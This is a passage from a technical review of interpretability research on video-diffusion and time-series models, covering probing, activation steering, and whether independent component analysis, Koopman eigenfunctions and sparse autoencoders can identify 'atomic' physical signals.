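The clean latent must contain information about gravity in a form that Kneifl and colleagues' linear probe can't read. The decoder can turn the latent back into the video, and gravity can be calculated from the ball's path there. Kneifl and colleagues say instead that the latent doesn't reveal gravity and that the model constructs this information.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, make a similar claim about plausibility. They ran three smaller diffusion models backwards from real videos to noise and probed the activations along the way. Probes on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan averaged 81% over IntPhys and a second benchmark, while linear probes on the latents performed at chance. They conclude that the latents carry no physical signal.

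In *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, Ghorbani (2026) calculated how much each part of Wan's clean latent changes between frames, a fixed nonlinear step with no training. A linear probe on the result picked the impossible video from an IntPhys pair 78% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing between paired videos is easier than judging videos one at a time. In these experiments, the networks seem to make physical quantities easier to decode linearly, but they don't create information that was missing from the input.

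Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one block at a time while the models generated videos. Plausibility was easiest to read from blocks in the middle and later parts of the networks, but noise reduced the videos' plausibility most when added to other blocks. In Wan, these were among the first nine.

### Reversing the motion in generated videos

To test steering, Kneifl and colleagues selected 52 random seeds for which each model normally generates a ball rolling to the left. They fitted a probe for direction to the activations of all the tokens together, which gives a separate weight vector for each token. During the first quarter of the denoising steps, they rotated each token's activation at one block of the network about a quarter of the way towards that token's weight vector. Software then tracked the ball in the finished video.

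| Condition and result | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushed right: ball rolls right | 45% | 35% | 31% |
| Prompt asks for right: ball rolls right | 30% | 1.7% | 4% |
| Pushed left: ball rolls right | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pushed left: ball still rolls left | 77% | 50% | 33% |

This is the best causal evidence in the three steering studies because it measures motion in the video rather than a probe's output. The sign of the push clearly matters, and in two models steering works far better than prompting for the motion. In Wan, the advantage over prompting is about eight of the 52 seeds.

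The last row suggests that the push also does considerable damage. Pushing a left-rolling ball to the left should change nothing, yet in Open-Sora only a third of the balls still rolled clearly left. The tracking software couldn't assign most of the others a direction. The leftward push is an incomplete control because it works against any accidental change to the right. Random vectors of the same strength would show how often a disturbance alone reverses the ball.

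The experiment also doesn't test a direction in the usual sense, because each of Wan's 32,760 tokens has its own steering vector. The weights of a ridge regression are a weighted sum of its training examples. If this probe is a ridge regression like the others, the steering pattern is therefore a blend of activations from 200 videos, with right-rolling balls counted positively and left-rolling balls negatively. It may work by specifying where the ball should be at each moment, much as the full steering tensor in Walrus may contain a picture of a vortex.

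When Kneifl and colleagues averaged the activations into a single vector and added it everywhere, steering failed. Weak steering had no clear effect, and strong steering ruined the video before the ball changed direction. They point out that the ball occupies only a few tokens, so averaging keeps about 3% of the signal, and adding the vector everywhere applies most of that to the background.

The three studies therefore disagree less than they appear to about whether one vector can steer motion or plausibility. Alam's success depends on measuring the result with the same probe that supplied the vector. The failure in V-JEPA 2 depends on using probe weights as steering vectors, and the failure in the diffusion models may come from adding the vector in the wrong places.

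They also disagree about the depth at which direction becomes readable, and this is harder to reconcile. Joseph and colleagues found that it becomes readable abruptly, a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. Kneifl and colleagues could read direction and the other quantities within the first few blocks and at every later depth. One possible reason is that each token in the diffusion models covers at least four frames of video, compared with two in V-JEPA 2, so more of the motion is available from the start. Probing an untrained version of each model would show how much of the early readability comes from the input format.

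A fairer test of a single steering vector for motion would add it only to the tokens on the ball. Kneifl and colleagues suggest this, but they leave open how to track those tokens when the edit changes the ball's path.

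## What separating dynamics into atomic signals would require

Even if steering changes only one feature, that feature may still combine simpler ones, as a ball's direction of motion combines its horizontal and vertical velocity. Many signals can also be split into elementary parts in more than one way. Showing that an SAE splits MOMENT's activations into "atomic signals" would therefore also require a reason to prefer one set of parts over another.

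### One signal, two decompositions

Take a tone whose loudness rises and falls:

(1 + m·cos(Wt))·cos(wt)

Here w is the frequency of the tone, W is the slower frequency at which its loudness varies, and m is the size of the variation. Multiplying this out gives

cos(wt) + (m/2)·cos((w + W)t) + (m/2)·cos((w − W)t)

Suppose the tone is at 10 Hz, its loudness varies once per second, and m is 0.5. The signal is then both a single tone whose amplitude swings between 0.5 and 1.5 and the sum of three steady tones at 9, 10 and 11 Hz, with amplitudes of 0.25, 1 and 0.25. The two formulas agree at every instant, so no measurement of the signal can distinguish between them.

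Knowing how a signal arose can settle which description is better. An AM radio transmitter varies the strength of a carrier wave, so changing m changes both side tones at once. Three tuning forks could produce the same sound, but silencing the 9 Hz fork would leave the other two unchanged. Tides are better described as a sum of steady tones. Spring and neap tides come mainly from adding a lunar tide with a period of 12.42 hours to a solar tide with a period of 12 hours, although the result looks like one tide of varying height. A network could forecast tides well using either description.

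More varied data can help too. In a modulated tone, the phases of the two side tones always sum to twice the phase of the middle one, which three unrelated sources would do only by coincidence. If this holds in thousands of recordings, the carrier and the envelope (the varying loudness) are better candidates for atomic signals because, unlike the three tones, they can vary independently. But this argument assumes that atomic signals vary independently. Research on identifiability examines which assumptions of this kind leave only one possible decomposition.

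### Recovering sources from mixtures

The best-understood case is linear independent component analysis (ICA), in which the measurements are x = As, where s is a vector of hidden sources and A is an unknown invertible matrix. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, review the main result. If the sources are statistically independent and at most one is Gaussian, the measurements determine both A and the sources, apart from the sources' order, scale and sign.

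Whether independent sources can be recovered from their mixtures depends on their distribution. Suppose two independent sources are each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated but not independent, because the difference is 0 whenever the sum is 2 or −2. Someone looking for independent components would therefore reject the sum and difference and keep the original sources. If the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, the sum and difference are independent too, and nothing in the data distinguishes them from the original sources.

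This result is close to what "atomic" should mean, but it holds only with as many measurements as sources. A single recording of the modulated tone gives one measurement, but the second formula has three tones.

The result also fails when the mixing is nonlinear. For example, if the measurements are wind speed and pressure, the first component can be the wind speed's percentile, and the second can be the pressure's percentile among all cases with the same wind speed. The second component is spread evenly from 0 to 100 whatever the wind speed, so the two are independent. Starting with pressure gives another independent pair, and neither pair has to be related to what drives the weather. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this construction to work by Darmois in the 1950s. It works for any number of measurements, so independence alone can't identify the sources of a nonlinear mixture.

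*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved a similar result for neural networks that try to separate the factors behind their data without labels. For any two or more independent hidden factors with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations mix every factor into every other without changing the overall distribution. A method given only the data can't tell the mixed factors from the originals. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to identify the models that separated the factors well without using labels.

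Separation may still be possible in practice despite the theorem, but it depends on assumptions about both the model and the data. Researchers should state these assumptions.

### Using time and interventions

Both negative results assume that the data points are drawn independently, but a time series has additional structure. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe two methods that use this structure.

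Time-contrastive learning suits sources whose behaviour changes over time, for example by becoming more variable. It cuts the series into segments and trains a network to identify which segment each time point came from. Given enough segments and unlimited data, applying linear ICA to the network's features recovers the sources. Intuitively, the sources must be independent within every segment, which rules out most false solutions.

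Permutation-contrastive learning suits sources whose statistics stay the same over time but which depend on their own past. It trains a network to distinguish pairs of neighbouring time points from pairs whose second point comes from a random time. It can separate the sources if each one's dependence on its past is strong enough and not purely Gaussian. Linear Gaussian sources can be separated only if their autocorrelations differ. The guarantees for both methods assume that training doesn't get stuck in a poor solution.

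These methods recover each source only up to some function of that source alone. If the true source is a frequency, a method might return its logarithm. So even a perfect identifiability result wouldn't determine the scale on which the component should be linear, which is a serious gap for the linear representation hypothesis.

Physical quantities often affect one another, so assuming they are independent is also doubtful. Causal representation learning allows the hidden variables to influence each other and uses interventions to tell them apart. *Concept Modulation Models* summarises a 2023 result that, for linear causal models with linear mixing, one perfect intervention per hidden variable is enough to identify them all and is necessary in the worst case. A perfect intervention sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. A simulator could provide such interventions, but a weather archive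 such as ERA5 can't. Steering is no substitute because it changes the network, not the system that produced the data.

For time series, *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists assumptions that can be used instead of independence alone, such as sparse relations between the hidden factors or interventions on the rule that updates them at each step. But the theory is least developed for hidden processes in continuous time, where physics would need it most. *Causal Representation Meets Stochastic Modeling under Generic Geometry* (2026) notes that these processes have received little attention and that most recent work assumes discrete time steps and invertible mixing.

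Knowing the equations helps a great deal. Yao, Muller and Locatello (2024), in *Marrying Causal Representation Learning with Dynamical Systems for Science*, study the constants that govern a trajectory, such as the growth rate and maximum size of a bacterial colony. If the form of the equation is known and different constants always give different trajectories, fitting the equation to the data recovers the constants. If the form is unknown, the constants are generally not identifiable. Comparing trajectories that share some constants can then isolate the shared ones as a group, but only up to an invertible transformation of the group.

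Even a known equation may contain constants that no data can separate. In dx/dt = abx, doubling a and halving b leaves the trajectory unchanged, so only the product ab is identifiable. The oscillator recurrence has the same problem because the frequency w and the time step d enter only through cos(wd). An SAE feature that tracked a alone would need information beyond the trajectory.

### Koopman eigenfunctions as candidate atoms

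Dynamical systems theory offers a definition of a component that doesn't use independence. A Koopman eigenfunction is a function of the system's state that is multiplied by a constant factor ν at each time step. The Koopman operator K turns any function ψ of the state into the function that gives ψ's value one step later. K is linear even when the system isn't, because the next value of ψ₁ + ψ₂ is the sum of their next values. An eigenfunction satisfies Kψ = νψ. Its next value depends only on its own current value, which makes it a natural candidate for an atomic signal.

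A standard example is the system

dx/dt = ax

dy/dt = b(y − x²)

The x² makes the second equation nonlinear. But x² obeys a simple equation of its own, d(x²)/dt = 2a·x². If we treat x² as a third coordinate, all three equations are linear. The eigenfunctions among their linear combinations are x, x² and

φ = y − b·x²/(b − 2a)

provided that b is not equal to 2a. With a = −1 and b = −4, this becomes φ = y − 2x². To check it, differentiate:

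dφ/dt = −4(y − x²) + 4x² = −4(y − 2x²) = −4φ

The table follows the system from x = 1 and y = 3.

| Time | x | x² | φ | y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.607 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.871 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.135 | 0.018 | 0.289 |

In each half unit of time, x is multiplied by 0.607, x² by 0.368 and φ by 0.135. The measured variable y is multiplied by 0.290 and then by 0.332, because it is a sum of two parts that decay at different rates. Treating y as elementary would require a complicated rule, whereas one number is enough to describe the decay of φ or of x².

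This still leaves too many candidates, because the product of two eigenfunctions is another eigenfunction, whose factor is the product of theirs. In the example, x³, x·φ, x²·φ and infinitely many others qualify. Keeping only a minimal set that generates the rest, such as x and φ, seems reasonable, but that set is not unique. Here x⁴ decays at the same rate as φ, so φ + c·x⁴ is an eigenfunction for every value of c and could replace φ. If b were −4.5, no whole-number power of x would match φ's rate, and this particular ambiguity would disappear.

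Oscillations give complex eigenfunctions. For an undamped oscillator with position x, velocity v and angular frequency w, each time step of length d multiplies the function x − i·v/w by e^(iwd). Its real and imaginary parts are coordinates that rotate in a plane, like the phase circle, so an atom of this kind needs two dimensions rather than one direction. The function's square is also an eigenfunction, with twice the frequency, so a feature at that frequency would pass the eigenfunction test even though the system contains no second oscillator.

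The modulated tone has the same ambiguity. If the state consists of the carrier's phase and the envelope's phase, then e^(iwt) and e^(iWt) are eigenfunctions, and the side tones are their products. But we could equally start with the middle tone and the upper side tone, and obtain the envelope by multiplying the upper side tone by the complex conjugate of the middle tone. Both pairs are minimal and generate everything else, so the Koopman definition doesn't determine which pair is atomic.

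### Systems without a finite set of atoms

A linear system with n dimensions has at most n eigenvalues, so it has a fixed, finite set of frequencies. A pendulum has a different frequency at every amplitude. For example, a swing of 90° to each side takes about 18% longer than a very small one. A finite linear model can therefore describe one amplitude well, or a narrow range of amplitudes approximately, but not all of them exactly.

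One remedy is to keep a rotating pair of coordinates and let the speed of rotation depend on the energy. Lusch, Kutz and Brunton did something similar in 2018, using an extra network to adjust the frequency to the state. This may well be the most natural description of a pendulum, but its phase is not an eigenfunction, because the factor at each step is no longer constant. The energy is still an eigenfunction, with a factor of 1. Multiplying any eigenfunction by any function of the energy gives another eigenfunction with the same factor, which adds to the ambiguity.

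Chaos is a greater obstacle. The variables of the Lorenz system stay within fixed bounds, yet two trajectories that start almost identically separate exponentially until they are as far apart as the system allows. In a linear system, the difference between two solutions is also a solution. If it grows exponentially, it keeps growing, and at least one of the two must leave any bounds. So no finite-dimensional linear system can reproduce the Lorenz variables exactly, whatever coordinates one adds. In chaotic systems that are mixing, the only Koopman eigenfunctions with finite variance are constants. A turbulent flow might therefore have few Koopman atoms or none, and a network that forecasts it well for a short time would have to be using something else.

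### What JEPA training finds

In *Koopman Invariants as Drivers of Emergent Time-Series Clustering in Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures*, Ruiz-Morales, Vanoost and colleagues argue that one form of training leads networks to learn Koopman eigenfunctions, though it wasn't designed to. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), such as V-JEPA 2, has an encoder that turns a window of data into a vector and a predictor that forecasts the vector for a later window. The training loss is the squared distance between the forecast and the later window's vector.

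Their theory assumes that each series stays in one of r regimes, such as sine waves or upward trends. Each regime has an indicator function, which is 1 for windows from that regime and 0 for all others. The function's value never changes along a series, so it is an eigenfunction with a factor of 1. If the encoder outputs these functions and the predictor is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, the loss is zero.

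Many other encoders also reach zero loss. One example is an encoder that gives every window the same vector, which carries no information about the window. Another encodes the phase of a noise-free sine wave as a point on a circle, and it reaches zero if the predictor rotates the point by the right amount. Consistent with this, Ruiz-Morales and colleagues, who restrict the predictor to a single matrix M, found that the result depends on keeping M close to the identity.

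The test used 18 synthetic regimes, with 10,000 series each, and an encoder that outputs 32 numbers. When M started as the identity, it stayed within 2.34% of the identity by the paper's measure and moved the centres of the 18 clusters by only 0.80% on average. When M started with random values, the loss was just as low and clusters still formed, but M was far from the identity. The paper's explanation is that any invertible matrix can transform the encoder's output, and it concludes that the constraint selects an interpretable solution over entangled ones.

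Constraining the predictor M to the identity can favour quantities that stay constant over quantities that oscillate, but it probably can't give each regime its own coordinate. If we replace the encoder's output f by Af, the matching predictor is AMA⁻¹, which is still the identity for every invertible A when M is the identity. The 18 regime functions all have the same factor, so any mixture of them is equally good. The dense M from a random start may also mean little, because 18 regimes span at most 18 of the 32 dimensions and the loss doesn't restrict M in dimensions that the encoder leaves unused.

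Ruiz-Morales and colleagues also tested a version with a small neural network as the predictor. They grouped the encoder's vectors into 18 clusters, which were 65% pure on average, against 39% for an autoencoder with the same encoder. This is good evidence that predicting in an internal space separates regimes better than reconstruction does. But a regime label only identifies which process produced a series and doesn't split that process into parts. They leave oscillations and slow decays, which would be closer to atomic signals, to future work.

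### Whether sparse autoencoders meet the conditions

An SAE relies on sparsity instead of independence or a rule for the dynamics. Without sparsity, one could mix the features with any invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the dictionary and get the same reconstruction. Sparsity reduces this freedom but, as Yao and colleagues point out, doesn't generally remove it.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give conditions under which sparsity is enough to identify the dictionary of features. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K dictionary directions with non-negative coefficients, and that any 2K directions are far from linearly dependent. They also assume that the inputs include every combination of K features, with enough variety in their strengths. The dictionary is then unique, up to order, among dictionaries of the same size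 with the same limit on active features. A smaller dictionary can describe the activations exactly only if it sometimes uses at least twice as many active features.

This theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so it can't establish that the hypothesis holds. The theorem's other conditions are also hard to meet with dynamics. Two features that always occur together can't be separated, and the two side tones in a dataset of modulated tones always occur together. Physical laws rule out many other combinations of features.

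The phase circle also violates the conditions. Covering a plane with non-negative coefficients requires at least three directions, and three vectors in a plane are always linearly dependent. Adding a constant vector to the activations can move the circle out of that plane and make three directions independent. But then all three are active at nearly every phase, so the inputs never include the combinations needed to distinguish them.

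Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theorem on two models that turn texts into vectors. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, which does not impose sparsity, the share was usually close to zero and never above 15%. The common features of text embeddings therefore seem fairly stable. No equivalent test exists for a forecasting or physics model.

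Other work on language models found much less agreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They matched features one to one, first by encoder weights and then by decoder weights, and counted a pair as shared if both methods matched it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared. In SAEs with 32,000 features trained on a layer of Pythia 160M, 42% were shared. Across nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features appeared in only one SAE.

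Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret, so a clear label doesn't show that a feature is one of the model's basic components. Agreement between dictionaries fell as they grew and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs than for SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty, which is a concern for Mishra's study of Chronos-T5 and the main work on GraphCast because both used TopK. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

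Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible features either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, reconstructions after training on 5 million activations preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. With 50 million, 29% matched. Their proof that two SAEs will eventually agree has to assume identifiability separately, because more data and better training can't guarantee it.

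Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that vary with the seed tend to cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that stay the same across seeds. Curved features would produce this pattern. If an SAE covers the phase circle with four directions, rotating all four together by any angle within the circle's plane covers it equally well, so different seeds would find the same plane but different directions within it.

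The usual cosine threshold of 0.7 would not detect this ambiguity. Two sets of four evenly spaced directions on a circle can always be paired so that matched directions are at most 45° apart. The cosine of 45° is 0.707, so all four would count as shared even though their positions on the circle are arbitrary. A threshold of 0.95 would reject about 60% of such pairings. Agreement between seeds is necessary for an atomic interpretation, but at a lenient threshold it isn't strong evidence for one.

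### Sparse autoencoders and the order of time

*Priors in Time* found that the standard SAE objective treats positions as independent, so shuffling all the activations in time changes neither the objective nor the best dictionary. Permutation-contrastive learning identifies hidden sources by distinguishing real time order from shuffled order, so by ignoring time order, a standard SAE discards information that could have made its components uniquely identifiable.

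Activations carry some information about the past because attention brings it in. In language models, *Priors in Time* found that the activations at up to 100 preceding positions explained as much as 80% of the variance of the current one. An SAE can therefore find a feature that lasts, but its objective does not favour that feature over one that switches on and off from one position to the next.

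A second result concerns SAEs that limit how many features can be active at once. If the activations lie on a smooth surface whose dimension is at least that limit, an SAE that reconstructs them accurately must sometimes activate different sets of features for neighbouring points. A trajectory that moves smoothly across the surface would then appear as a series of separate features switching on and off, and someone reading the SAE's output might mistake these switches for events in the data.

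*Priors in Time* proposes an alternative that splits each activation into a part predicted from earlier activations and a new part, and applies the sparsity penalty only to the new part. To test it, the researchers divided a language model's activations into slow and fast components and measured how similar each type of feature was to each component, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Features | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
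| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

The split works as intended on text and would probably help with trends and seasonal patterns, which standard SAEs may break up. But it doesn't solve the problem of finding atomic signals. A noise-free oscillation is entirely predictable, so all of it could end up in the part without a sparsity penalty, where nothing makes the method separate one oscillation from another.

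### Tests for atomic signals

A convincing test needs data whose components are known. An experimenter could generate one dataset from a carrier, an envelope and a trend, varying their settings independently, and a second from three tones with unrelated phases and amplitudes. If the method finds the same components in both datasets, those components come from assumptions built into the method rather than from the data. The experimenter should also state in advance which alternative answers count as correct, such as log frequency in place of frequency.

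Each pair of learned and true components should have a graded recovery score, because a single score for all the components together isn't enough. Suppose the true components s₁ and s₂ are independent with equal variance, and a method returns their sum and their difference. Regressing s₁ on both outputs gives an R² of 1, the same as if the method had separated the components perfectly. Regressing s₁ on either output alone gives an R² of 0.5, which shows that the outputs are mixtures.

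*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) reports an R² of 0.959 for known factors in a simulated process with interventions, but measures it with a nonlinear probe. If that probe takes all the learned variables as input at once, the score shows that the information is present, but not that each variable holds one factor. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) found that different summary scores for separation don't always agree about the same model. Publishing the full table of pairings between learned variables and known factors avoids having to choose one summary score.

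Next, the components should recur across random seeds. Testing this requires retraining the SAE several times and, for small models, retraining the forecaster as well. Directions are comparable only between SAEs trained on the same network, because separately trained networks don't share coordinates. For separately trained forecasters, one can instead correlate the components' values over the same inputs. Comparing the subspaces that groups of features span is also useful. If the subspaces agree across seeds but the individual directions don't, the subspace is the better candidate for an atom.

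Changing one component inside the network should then change only the matching property of the forecast, by the amount that the generating equations imply. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that fitted a model to synthetic series with known causes, fixed one of the model's hidden inputs at one moment, and compared the resulting changes with the true ones. The correlations averaged between 0.13 and 0.21 and varied widely between simulations. The changes had the right sign only 58% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. The model comes with a theory of when its components are identifiable, so such a theory doesn't by itself ensure that components respond correctly.

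Components also have to combine correctly, which requires more than activations that add up, as they appeared to do in Chronos. The modulated tone consists of tones at 9, 10 and 11 Hz, so raising its carrier by 2 Hz should move them to 11, 12 and 13 Hz. If the network's components were the three separate tones, raising the middle one by 2 Hz would leave tones at 9, 11 and 12 Hz, which would change the envelope. Editing the carrier and the envelope together should give the product of the new carrier and the new envelope, as the formula predicts.

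The components should explain nearly all of both the activations and the forecast. To test this for the SAE trained on MOMENT, one could replace the part of the activations that it fails to reconstruct, first with that part's average and then with the corresponding part from an unrelated series. If either replacement changes the forecast a lot, the list of components is incomplete.

The hardest test is to predict from the components alone. This means taking their values at the last observed time, discarding everything else, advancing each by its own rule and converting the result into a forecast. In the Koopman example, x and φ pass this test because each needs only its own decay rate. The measured variable y fails because its future also depends on x. Starting from y = 3, its value after half a unit of time is 0.871 if x was 1 but 0.406 if x was 0. For a pendulum, the rule would have to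 let the speed of rotation depend on the energy. For a chaotic system, the comparison with the full network is fair only for as long as that network can still forecast.

A network can forecast accurately and still have no components that pass the test. If it continues a series by copying earlier cycles, as some time-series models seem to do, the next value depends on which part of the past its attention selects. Components read from the last time step would then not be enough to reproduce the forecast, even if an SAE separated the activations cleanly.
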